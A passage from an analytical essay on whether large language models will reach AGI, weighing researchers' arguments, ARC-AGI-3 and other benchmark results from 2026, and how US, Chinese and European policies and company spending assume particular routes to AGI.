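2. Evolution found them through an enormous search, which tested each design by how well a mind grew from it over a lifetime.
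3. People have found few of these ideas, and not very impressive ones.
4. What LLMs can do is only weak evidence that they have the rest, because they do badly on truly novel tasks and need far more data than people do.

Benson-Tilsen accepts that AI keeps mastering new tasks, but questions whether this shows that it will master tasks unlike any in its training data. He thinks children work out the concept of a chair largely for themselves and then attach the word to it, whereas LLMs get their concepts from human writing. In 2023 he gave AGI a 3–10% chance within 10 to 15 years, with a median date of about 2075. The late date follows from his premises, since each further breakthrough AGI needs lengthens the wait.

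According to Benson-Tilsen, Demski gives about a 50% chance of rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029. Demski replied that companies keep changing the training method when it reaches a limit. A model trained only to predict text can at best match what people have written. Training on human feedback raised the limit to what people can recognize as good. Reasoning training raised it again, because a computer can check an answer that no person could have produced. These were two substantial changes within about two years, and Demski saw no reason to expect such changes to stop.

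A participant named Mateusz objected that this was a game of whack-a-mole, because Demski could suggest a fix for each shortcoming that anyone named, but there would be others that nobody had thought of. Demski accepted the comparison but said it supported his argument, since AI developers can fail and try again as often as they like. He added that they don't need to fix everything themselves, because if LLMs become good enough at AI research, they can take over the search for whatever is still missing.

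Demski and Benson-Tilsen agreed in 2025 that LLMs were poor at novel work. Demski gave the example of mathematics, where models explained textbook material well but made basic mistakes when a question departed from it, and their attempts to prove new theorems usually contained a hidden logical error. Within about a year, AI systems were proving famous conjectures, sometimes by methods that specialists had not expected. Poor performance on novel problems was one of Benson-Tilsen's main reasons for doubting LLMs, and in mathematics that reason no longer holds. He could reply that proving somebody else's conjecture is different from inventing concepts that mathematicians go on to use, which he had already said would impress him.

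His point about data has held up better. Demski responded by citing the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on about as much text as a person encounters. With some design changes and repeated passes over the text, transformers reached the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. This shows that LLMs can learn from much less data than they usually get, but GPT-2 was far less capable than an educated adult.

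### Who thinks LLMs are enough

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he still called LLMs a dead end in July 2026. He often compares LLMs with small children, using figures reported in Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*. A typical LLM trains on about 20 trillion words and word fragments, or around 60 terabytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for around 16,000 hours, during which the eyes have sent the brain roughly 100 terabytes, at 2 megabytes a second. LeCun concludes that AI needs to learn from the physical world and that more text won't be enough.

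The comparison doesn't show that a mind needs all this visual data. Most of it is repetition, because a room looks nearly the same from one second to the next. Children blind from birth receive none of it and still learn to speak and reason. LeCun's argument is stronger for robots and other machines that must act in the world than for intelligence in general.

Gary Marcus thinks LLMs can't reason reliably with explicit symbols and rules, and would add these to neural networks. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests, cares most about how efficiently a system learns something new. His foundation, ARC Prize, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concluded in January that AI reasoning was still limited by the knowledge models had picked up in training. For a time, the foundation also wrote on its home page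 that it believed new ideas were "still needed".

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind takes a middle position. He wants to push scaling as far as it will go, but has said AGI may also need one or two major advances. Demski and Alexander lean toward thinking today's approach will be enough. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argues that new paradigms mattered in the past when scaling an old one stopped improving results, and that LLMs have not reached that point. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, goes further and thinks AGI may already exist.

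These positions are closer than they sound. Many people think continual learning and better world models are among the things missing. If OpenAI gave an LLM a working method of continual learning and the LLM reached AGI, Hassabis could count the method as one of the advances he had in mind, and Demski could count it as one more change by a company that had already made two. LeCun's position is easier to refute because he thinks the whole approach is wrong.

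### Surveys of experts

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey in which 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, about two thirds of them academics.

The survey question was about scaling current approaches, though people often retell the result as three quarters of experts thinking that LLMs will never lead to AGI. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 from an LLM with a new kind of memory could have answered "very unlikely". The respondents also chose to take part, so they may not be typical of the field. Most importantly, the survey is old. Reasoning models were only a few months old when the results came out, and respondents could not have known about any AI developments in 2026.

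The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel more recently, from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The experts' median date for AGI was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. The institute also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its summary gives only the dates, which are compatible with several views about which methods could lead to AGI.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters, about 20 years before each group expected AGI. They may have thought AI would still lack something important. The gap may also reflect the institute's demanding definition of AGI, which covers every non-physical occupation.

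The panel thought AI could transform the world without reaching AGI. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be at least comparable to that of agriculture, including an 11% chance of an impact like the rise of humans. Their median dates imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by then. Averages and medians aren't exactly comparable, but on these numbers a planner who waited for AGI would be too late in many of the cases where AI transforms the world.

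### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 tests the ability Chollet thought AI lacked. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People with no preparation solved all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.37%.

The score depends on efficiency as well as success. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that each level counts as

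score = (human actions / AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. At launch, the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. An AI that needs twice as many actions gets 25% for the level, and one that needs three times as many gets 11%. Squaring penalizes trial and error heavily, and it also makes progress look more sudden than it is, because a model that cuts its total number of moves by two thirds can go from 11% to 100%.

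How the test handles memory turned out to matter a great deal. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and its reasoning disappears after every action. OpenAI objected in July that this understated what its models could do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the alternative, which keeps the model's reasoning between actions and condenses older material when it gets too long. ARC Prize later adopted a similar setup as a second official condition. These are some of the results:

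| Model | Standard setup | Keeping its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, though it is unclear whether the standard setup treated it and OpenAI's models equally. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different setups. The Next Web acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this comparison. Astra was still a very large improvement under either setup.

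The setup affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% when it could keep its earlier work, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort when it couldn't. Much of its apparent inability to learn was therefore forgetting between moves, which ordinary engineering fixed. This gives some support to the view that incremental improvements will be enough to reach AGI.

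Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but not software built for the test. When researchers gave the older Claude Opus 4.6 hand-made software of this kind, the model scored 97.1% on a game the software's writers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the insight had come from the writers. Astra's memory features contained no such help.

Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 96% of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and about half as many on average. The people were drawn from about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. As it played, Astra invented a compact notation for each game's objects and rules and used it to plan. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote its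 own search programs and simulations.

These are world models and symbolic reasoning, which LeCun and Marcus thought LLMs lacked. Marcus could fairly reply that a neural network writing and running symbolic programs is close to the hybrid he has long recommended. LeCun could reply that a game with a few fixed rules is nothing like a real kitchen. Similarly, ARC Prize says the games are predictable and have definite goals, and it said from the start that solving them would not prove AGI.

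Small systems have caught up on the previous version of the test too. In the ARC Prize competition, where entries run offline, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, used open-source AI.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these scores whether Astra depended on a new idea or on more of the existing ones. But a forecaster could have predicted the scores without knowing which it was. When GPT-5.6 came out, Alberto Romero noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that AI would master the test by the end of the year if the trend continued. Astra did so in September.

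### Claims that AGI has arrived

After OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, said "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's Greg Brockman called Astra the beginning of the AGI era and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Both companies profit from enthusiasm about AI, so the test results are a better guide to whether AGI has arrived than these statements.

The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. OpenAI reported these scores, among others:

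| Test | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0, using a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam, long professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, work on a command line | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench, automating office work | 41.4% |

Astra is superb at mathematics but much less reliable at the work most people are paid for. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and a model that fails more than half of a set of office tasks does not clearly meet that definition. In October 2026, EconoTimes noted that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work. Low scores on hard tests don't prove that Astra falls short of the definition, since people would fail many of these tasks too.

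Astra has no result on several classic tests. Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005 testing whether AI can do the jobs people are paid to do, and Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a robot can walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. The AGI Society warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and Astra only helped check it.

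Marcus answered Huang by pointing to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had published. They would regard success on eight as strong evidence of generality. One is to turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, and Astra's work on Navier–Stokes is a good example. Another is to master almost any new video game within hours. ARC-AGI-3 makes this more believable but doesn't establish it, because its games are so simple. Others, such as writing Pulitzer-caliber books and making Nobel-caliber discoveries with little human help, are beyond almost everyone.

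The public evidence does not yet show that AGI, as defined here, has arrived. At the beginning of 2026, it seemed plausible that LLMs would need a new paradigm to reason about unfamiliar problems, infer hidden rules and learn from few attempts. They now do each of these well in at least some settings.

### Learning from experience

The lack of continual learning is the best-supported remaining gap between LLMs and AGI. An LLM's weights stay fixed after training, so anything it learns while working has to fit into its notes and context. Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that this is a deep limitation of LLMs.

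Byrnes imagines training an LLM on text stripped of all linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) and then giving it linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. A student has to understand matrix multiplication before eigenvectors, and learns each idea through slow changes to the connections in the brain. An LLM has to make sense of the whole chain of ideas in the limited number of steps it takes to produce each word. It can write notes, but Byrnes thinks it would find them as unintelligible as the textbooks, because its weights haven't changed.

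A commenter named Alex replied that an LLM could write explanations suited to itself. If it worked out what a matrix does and put that into plain words, it could build on that explanation next time. Reinforcement learning could reward models for writing notes that help them later. Alex agreed that current models were bad at this and that the approach might be very inefficient, but pointed out that human progress in linear algebra was slow too.

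Nobody has run the experiment, which would mean training a large model from scratch on carefully filtered text. Byrnes instead offered as evidence that mathematicians had not seen LLMs produce useful new conceptual frameworks, and that LLMs fell back on familiar ideas when the work was original enough. The proofs of autumn 2026 weaken both observations. Astra's notes on ARC-AGI-3 were also the kind that Alex had in mind, since Astra invented a notation and then used it to plan. But a game takes far less learning than a branch of mathematics, so the result doesn't settle whether notes can replace months of experience.

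Some researchers are trying to change the weights directly. In February 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI described a network that reads a document and produces a small update to an LLM's weights, without the usual slow training. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning because it puts existing knowledge into a model, whereas he wants a system that repeatedly builds new understanding on what it has just learned.

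Progress here is hard to follow because most benchmarks give a model separate tasks and don't measure whether it improves from one to the next. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, has made this criticism and is designing tests of how much agents learn. Until such tests are common, the evidence will come mainly from long, messy jobs. Byrnes's own example of what LLMs can't do is to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. Few people could do that either, but AI has trouble with much more modest versions, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* still lists running a business among the things AI struggles with.

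AI may not need continual learning to speed up its own development. Alex argued that models already have the knowledge of statistics, programming and machine learning that AI research uses, and that the field still has plenty of useful discoveries to make without a new body of concepts. If so, LLMs could find the method that leads to AGI even if they can't reach AGI themselves. LeCun and Byrnes would then be right about the limits of LLMs, but the new method could still arrive about as soon as the people who disagree with them expect AGI.

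## What government and company strategies assume

Governments and companies usually plan around an assumption about whether LLMs will reach AGI, even though they don't have to settle the question. They may assume that AI will keep improving steadily, that today's methods will produce AGI, or that AGI will come from a method nobody has described yet. Officials rarely say which they expect. What they monitor, what they fund and what would make them change course are better evidence of their assumptions than general praise of breakthroughs, which doesn't commit them to anything.

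### Two early positions

In October 2016, a committee of the White House's National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The committee judged that long-term concerns about superintelligent "General AI" should have "little impact on current policy" (quoted in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, a 2016 commentary by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI). Experts in industry thought General AI was at least decades away, and the committee thought the government should adopt almost the same near-term policies whether or not the fears were justified.

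Google's researchers published the transformer eight months later. The committee could not have known about it, but its second reason is stronger than it may seem, because a government doesn't need a forecast to adopt a policy that is worth having in every plausible future. However, some preparations take years, such as training specialists and building the ability to test models, and a government that waits until AGI is clearly close will start these too late.

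The committee also wanted officials to track milestones on the way to General AI. Researchers had suggested looking for success at broader, less structured tasks, which is a good sign because it would be visible whatever method a system used. But the committee asked only for regular reports and did not say what the government should do when AI reached a milestone.

In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the British government said it took seriously the "long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI whose goals conflict with what people want, and the "unforeseeable changes" this would bring. It also promised to monitor AI progress more closely. It called the consequences of AGI unforeseeable but said little about which methods might produce it. Britain has since put a small amount of money into other methods. In 2024 its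 Advanced Research and Invention Agency began a £42 million program to cut the cost of AI hardware a thousandfold, partly through alternatives to today's digital chips.

### The American plan to win the next breakthrough

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by quoting President Trump, who said that breakthroughs in transformative technologies could "reshape the global balance of power". Most of the plan is about using and building more of what already exists. The White House wanted less regulation, faster adoption, better scientific datasets and many more data centers, and argued that "it is the uses of technology that create economic growth".

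One short part of the plan, "Advance the Science of AI", discusses breakthroughs. In it, the White House called LLMs a paradigm shift, said future breakthroughs might change AI as much, and recommended investing in research on "new and transformative paradigms". But the plan focuses on the United States making such breakthroughs first and has much less about noticing one made by someone else. The closest it comes is a recommendation to test leading American and foreign models for security risks, which would reveal a new method only after someone had built a powerful model with it.

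The White House's 2026 budget request didn't match its words very well. It proposed cutting the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic computer science, by more than half. The request kept AI research roughly level but would have shrunk research in neuroscience and mathematics, and a new paradigm could easily come from either field. Congress rejected the overall cut.

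The Pentagon, now called the Department of War (2026), wrote in its January AI strategy that AI would redefine military affairs over the next decade. It described this as "a race" driven by "the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation". The strategy's motto is "speed wins", as quoted in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The department assumes that private companies will keep producing better AI and that the military's main problem is adopting it fast enough.

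Adopting commercial AI quickly is partly a hedge, because it doesn't commit the military to any one method. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave defense and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so they could bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. If a new company built something better than an LLM, an agency with the revised rules could start using it within weeks. The hedge fails if the inventor is a foreign government or a company that won't sell.

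The Pentagon's own construction plans commit it more to large-scale computing. In written testimony to a House subcommittee in May, its AI chief described an "AI Arsenal" of data centers (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). The biggest would use at least 100 megawatts each and train the largest models on classified data, while the smallest would fit on a truck.

### A committee that must consider several routes

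Congress has asked the Pentagon to think further ahead. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". By December it had become the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee in the annual defense bill, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). The new name was vaguer, but AGI remained part of the committee's job. Lawfare points out that the law does not define AGI.

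The final wording, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), leaves unusually open how AGI might come about. The committee must analyze the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could enable AGI, including today's leading models, world models, agents, neuromorphic computing (hardware that imitates neurons), ideas from cognitive science and new chip designs. It can also consider methods not on the list, because the section includes "such other technologies as the Steering Committee determines appropriate".

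The phrase "forecasted trajectory" fits some of these better than others. Analysts can extend a trend in the performance of leading models, but for a discovery no one has identified yet, they would need something like an estimate of how long it will take. The committee could make such estimates and choose events that would trigger a change of policy, but the law doesn't require it to do either.

The committee may not have the time, because most of its members are very senior, including the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the second-ranking officers of the armed services. Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and required only a meeting every three months and a report by January 31, 2027. Depending on when it started, it might meet only three or four times before then. Basumallik and colleagues think busy members could hand the work to subordinates,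 who would produce something that satisfies Congress but leaves out the hard questions.

The law required the Pentagon to set up the committee by April 1, 2026. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by June 30 that it had done so or that the committee had met, although the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either. Stanley belongs to the committee by law, but he mentioned neither the committee nor AGI in his written testimony six weeks after the deadline. This is only weak evidence of neglect, since he was there to describe current programs. The committee dissolves at the end of 2027, so it will have 11 months after its report is due to act on its findings.

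In a March 2026 letter, published in his office's *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), Senator Jim Banks told the Pentagon that nobody knew whether progress would be fast or slow, and that it should prepare for "a variety of possibilities" and avoid "strategic surprises". He cited DeepSeek, which he said had caught much of the national security community unprepared. If Amodei was right that DeepSeek's model was roughly on trend, the surprise came from not following the trend closely enough, and better forecasts of incremental progress would have prevented it.

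Most of the questions in Banks's letter concern China's progress with the kinds of AI that already exist. He asked how the two countries compare in training compute, and how the United States could detect a secret Chinese project from its power use, cooling, chip purchases and buildings. These signs would help find a giant data center, but not a small team whose method needs little compute, which is the case Byrnes worries about. Banks also asked whether AI could start improving itself rapidly enough to give one country a lasting lead. If it could, the next paradigm might come from AI systems working in an ordinary data center, so watching data centers would still be useful.

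### "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their correspondence. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition. The new name also applies to ordinary AI, so it is very weak evidence of whether the government expects AI to surpass people.

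On the same day, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord. According to IANS, it asks each company for internal controls, a safety team, outside audits and a board committee to check that problems get fixed, but creates no enforceable federal requirements. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. All six companies build LLMs or supply the chips for them. A voluntary agreement with today's leading companies works best if they are also the ones that build AGI.

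A White House task force on AI held its first meeting in October. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* lists its concerns as cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The task force plans a system through which AI companies would give the government early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". These are failures of existing models, so a company that found a working method of continual learning would have no obvious reason to report it. The government could fix this with little effort by also asking companies to report unexpectedly large gains in ability from a new method, although companies would be reluctant to reveal their best trade secrets.

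### Adoption and alternatives in China

Observers often describe American companies as racing to AGI and China as concentrating on adoption. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), which summarizes a meeting of about 80 people at the US Capitol, similarly reports that American firms often stress "frontier breakthroughs", while China's "AI Plus" strategy puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, helped organize and pay for the meeting, so the participants may have been more worried about AGI than most officials are.

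China's AI Plus policy, which the State Council set out in August 2025, emphasizes adoption. It aims for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A government could want this whether or not it expected AGI. But in the same document the State Council called for new basic model designs and for exploring several technical routes. This is about as direct as the American plan's sentence on new paradigms.

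Some Chinese institutions work on those other routes. China's national AI plan of 2017 listed brain-inspired computing among its research priorities. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 under the computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu, aims to build AI that learns many tasks from little data, guided by values of its own. Zhu contrasts this approach with training LLMs on huge amounts of text. The institute has not produced anything that competes with the best LLMs. But anyone who judges China's chances of reaching AGI only by its supply of advanced chips assumes that LLMs are the only route.

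Stanley cites expert estimates that the Chinese state has also invested $150–300 billion over recent decades in the energy and computing that AI relies on, compared with tens of billions in coordinated American federal investment. The figures come from an official asking Congress for money and include power supplies that serve many other purposes. Even so, they suggest that China has not left the development of powerful AI to others.

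### Advice to Europe

European officials have made some of the boldest public statements about AI timelines. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025), a report from RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, quotes a 2025 speech in which European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year". The Commission also wrote in its AI Continent Action Plan that "the next generation of frontier AI models" might bring a leap toward AGI. Both statements assume that AGI will come from better versions of today's models.

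Negele and colleagues reviewed about 300 sources and concluded that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They compared forecasts and asked whether a shortage of data, compute or better algorithms would stop progress before then. Companies had already trained on most of the good text on the internet by late 2024, but reinforcement learning gave them a way to keep making progress. Power supply looked like the main limit on compute, but it probably wouldn't stop compute from growing before 2030.

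They find algorithms the hardest of the three to extrapolate. The current paradigm might reach a dead end and force developers to return to an earlier branch of research, or someone might make another breakthrough on the scale of the transformer. They also acknowledge the argument that AGI could require several paradigm shifts and take much longer. This list of ways an unforeseen method could change a forecast is fairly complete. Their conclusion that the uncertainty mostly favors faster progress is less convincing, because the dead end they describe would slow it down.

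The report also shows how quickly a plan can become outdated without any new paradigm. Negele and colleagues wrote that if METR's time horizons kept doubling every seven months, AI would complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate by 2031. In November 2026, METR reported a time horizon of 27 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, or 2.6 more doublings, which AI would reach around September 2027 at the newer pace. The tasks have changed in the meantime and the trend may slow, but at that pace, a strategy based on the 2031 date would have over three years less than planned.

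Negele and colleagues think Europe is badly prepared. Its AI companies are 6 to 12 months behind the leaders, it hosts only about 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and its electricity costs much more than America's. These mostly measure how well Europe can compete using current methods. If the next method needed far less compute, they would matter much less than having the right researchers, and Europe would look stronger. LeCun's AMI Labs, for instance, has its headquarters in Paris.

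They mainly recommend that the Commission's president order an AGI Preparedness Report, similar to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. It would cover how Europe could benefit from AGI without becoming dependent on others, how its institutions should prepare for rapid change, and how it could help keep the world stable. Most of the answers would be useful regardless of how AGI was built. They also want the EU to become better at following AI progress, but officials who test only the leading LLMs won't notice when another technology is about to replace them.

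### Thresholds based on compute

Some laws also assume scaling, because they use training compute to identify powerful models. If a general-purpose model's training took more than 10^25 calculations, the EU's AI Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk" and subjects it to extra requirements. California's 2025 law on advanced AI uses a threshold of 10^26. These thresholds are practical because a company can estimate the number before training begins, but they work only as long as powerful models need a lot of compute. A brain-like AGI that needed as little as Byrnes expects would take hundreds or thousands of times less compute to train than the EU threshold.

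The AI Act partly addresses this problem. It allows the European Commission to change the threshold as algorithms become more efficient, and to designate a model as risky on other grounds even if it falls below the threshold. That is enough for gradual improvement, because officials can lower the threshold every few years. After a sudden breakthrough, the Commission would depend on its power to designate individual models, which it could use only after finding out about the model.

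The Federation of American Scientists suggests that governments watch for abilities that matter to national security, such as automating research, working independently for long periods or contributing to military decisions. These signposts apply to any method, but they give later warning than compute thresholds do. Officials can know about a huge training run before it starts, but tests can detect a new method only once it is good at something. A government could reasonably use both compute thresholds and ability tests.

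The participants at the Federation's meeting also favored "no-regrets" actions that would be worth taking under many timelines. The 2016 White House committee had used almost the same reasoning to conclude that General AI should have little effect on policy, whereas the participants in 2025 used it to argue for starting early. Between the two, people had changed their views on how much time they had and on which actions were worthwhile, which now included contingency plans for losing control of an AI system.

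Some advisers to the US government deliberately avoid assuming which technical method will lead to AGI. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* introduces a RAND project that treats "timelines, technical paradigms, and implications" as uncertain but plans for AGI as a credible possibility. They argue that dismissing this possibility would leave the country without worked-out ideas when AGI arrived. The Atlantic Council's Commission on AI wants a lasting national strategy that the government can adapt as the technology changes. This is good advice, but it would be more useful if the commission had named a development that should cause the government to change its strategy.

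### What company spending shows

Companies put far more money into today's methods than into replacing them. According to Stanley, private spending on AI infrastructure exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and the leading AI companies raised more than $120 billion from investors. Safe Superintelligence, started by OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, and AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in March 2026. Together, these two well-known companies pursuing new ideas had raised about 1% of what companies spent on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone.

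The 1% figure understates interest in alternatives, mainly because ideas cost much less to test than data centers cost to build. The original transformer needed only eight chips, so $1 billion could pay for many experiments of that kind. Large companies also fund unusual research. Google DeepMind, for example, has built world models, including Genie 3, which generates simulated environments that users can explore. On the other hand, Safe Superintelligence has not published its method, which may well be an extension of LLMs.

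Sutskever made a related argument in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and AI was now returning to an age of research, this time with very big computers. He thought the difference in research budgets was smaller than it looked, because larger companies use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among many products. He had an obvious interest in saying this. A company that can only run small tests may also still overlook a method whose advantage, like the transformer's, grows with compute.

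Large companies don't use all their compute for scaling, either. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. It estimated that only a minority of the research and development spending went to the final training runs of released models, and the rest went to experiments and other research. Some of this work must have tested new ideas, though most of it was probably about improving LLMs. OpenAI does not publish how much went to each.

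Building data centers is also poor evidence of what a company believes about AGI, since hundreds of millions of people already use LLMs, which need data centers to run. An executive who thought LLMs would never become AGI could still buy chips, expecting customers to pay for better coding tools. Companies may also overbuild out of fear of falling behind. Negele and colleagues point out that investors might wait to see whether earlier projects have paid off before financing larger ones, but that the leading developers may think this too slow.

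### Would the chips serve a new method?

Buying chips is a bet on scaling only to the extent that the chips would be useless for anything else. Today's AI chips are good at matrix multiplication, which nearly every kind of neural network needs, so a replacement for the transformer could probably use them. Data center buildings and power supplies are even more flexible, and they take the longest to get. OpenAI and Meta have each planned a 5-gigawatt data center project, and Negele and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could require 68 gigawatts worldwide by 2027, slightly more than Poland's total generating capacity.

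Some hardware depends much more heavily on a single architecture. Etched, a startup that raised $120 million in 2024, designs chips that run only transformers. This specialization makes the chips faster, but they would be nearly worthless if transformers went out of use. A method based on analog computing would make even ordinary AI chips obsolete.

A rough calculation shows that this risk need not deter buyers. Counting only the transformer since 2010 gave a 24% chance of another advance of that size within five years, about the useful life of a chip. Suppose any such advance replaces the transformer, and half of the possible replacements would run badly on today's chips. The chance of the chips becoming obsolete early is then 12%. If this happened, it would on average come halfway through their life and destroy half their value, so the expected loss is about 6%. A company with plenty of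 customers could easily accept that. Even executives who thought a new paradigm fairly likely would therefore go on buying chips, so we can't infer from their purchases that they have ruled one out.

Existing chips could make a breakthrough much more important. If Byrnes is right that a human-level system could run on a single gaming card, a data center with 100,000 more powerful chips could run at least 100,000 copies. A small group might make the discovery, but the companies with the most compute could use it on the largest scale as soon as they learned how it worked. So a government preparing for an unforeseen method would still have good reason to know who owns the big data centers, even if training required only a tiny part of one.

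### The charge that AGI gets too much weight

Some critics think governments already pay AGI too much attention. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, for the Carnegie Endowment, O'Shaughnessy (2023) argued that officials have limited time, money and political capital, so concern about a hypothetical superintelligence distracts them from known problems such as privacy, discrimination and unreliable products. One example was a set of voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023. They covered only models more powerful than any then available, so they did little about the products the companies were already selling.

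O'Shaughnessy also worried that a belief that superintelligence is near could make extreme restrictions on trade with China seem justified, and that compulsory licenses for training AI could shut out small companies. Another concern was that treating AI as a matter of national security moves decisions to bodies where civil rights groups have little say. Even if AGI is possible, these criticisms apply whenever a government accepts large and certain harms to prevent something whose likelihood it has not worked out.

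O'Shaughnessy thought that AI could not keep improving at the same pace without new breakthroughs, and that research into new paradigms might never succeed. A year later, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and progress sped up. He may have been right that something new was necessary, but it came quickly. He treated the uncertainty of breakthroughs as a reason to give superintelligence less weight, but, as Alexander argued, it also means a breakthrough could come early.

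In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, Salvaggio (2025) argued that policymakers were adopting the AI industry's goals as their own, and that the public suffers when they believe the hype. For example, expecting AGI to solve climate change gives people an excuse to use more energy now and postpone difficult decisions. He relied partly on the AAAI survey, in which most respondents doubted that scaling alone would yield AGI. He also complained that nobody agrees what AGI is. In one interview with a former White House adviser, the definition changed several times and ended as systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, which he said was broad enough to include a pocket calculator.

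Salvaggio also describes a "goal lottery", in which researchers choose goals to suit the money, data and tools that happen to be available. AI research has focused on what can be done with huge amounts of online data partly because companies have so much of it. If he is right, the dominance of LLMs is weaker evidence than it seems that no better method exists, and a government that wanted to avoid surprises would fund research on other methods.

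Governments can overestimate the chance of AGI and still give too little weight to unforeseen methods. Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that today's methods will produce AGI by 2035, and never consider any others. If the right figures are 25% for today's methods and, independently, 15% for a new one, the total chance is 1 − (0.75 × 0.85) = 36%. The officials' estimate is then too high, even though it leaves out the new method. If a critic persuades them to lower it to 25%, they will be right about today's methods, but their total will be too low because it still leaves out the new one.

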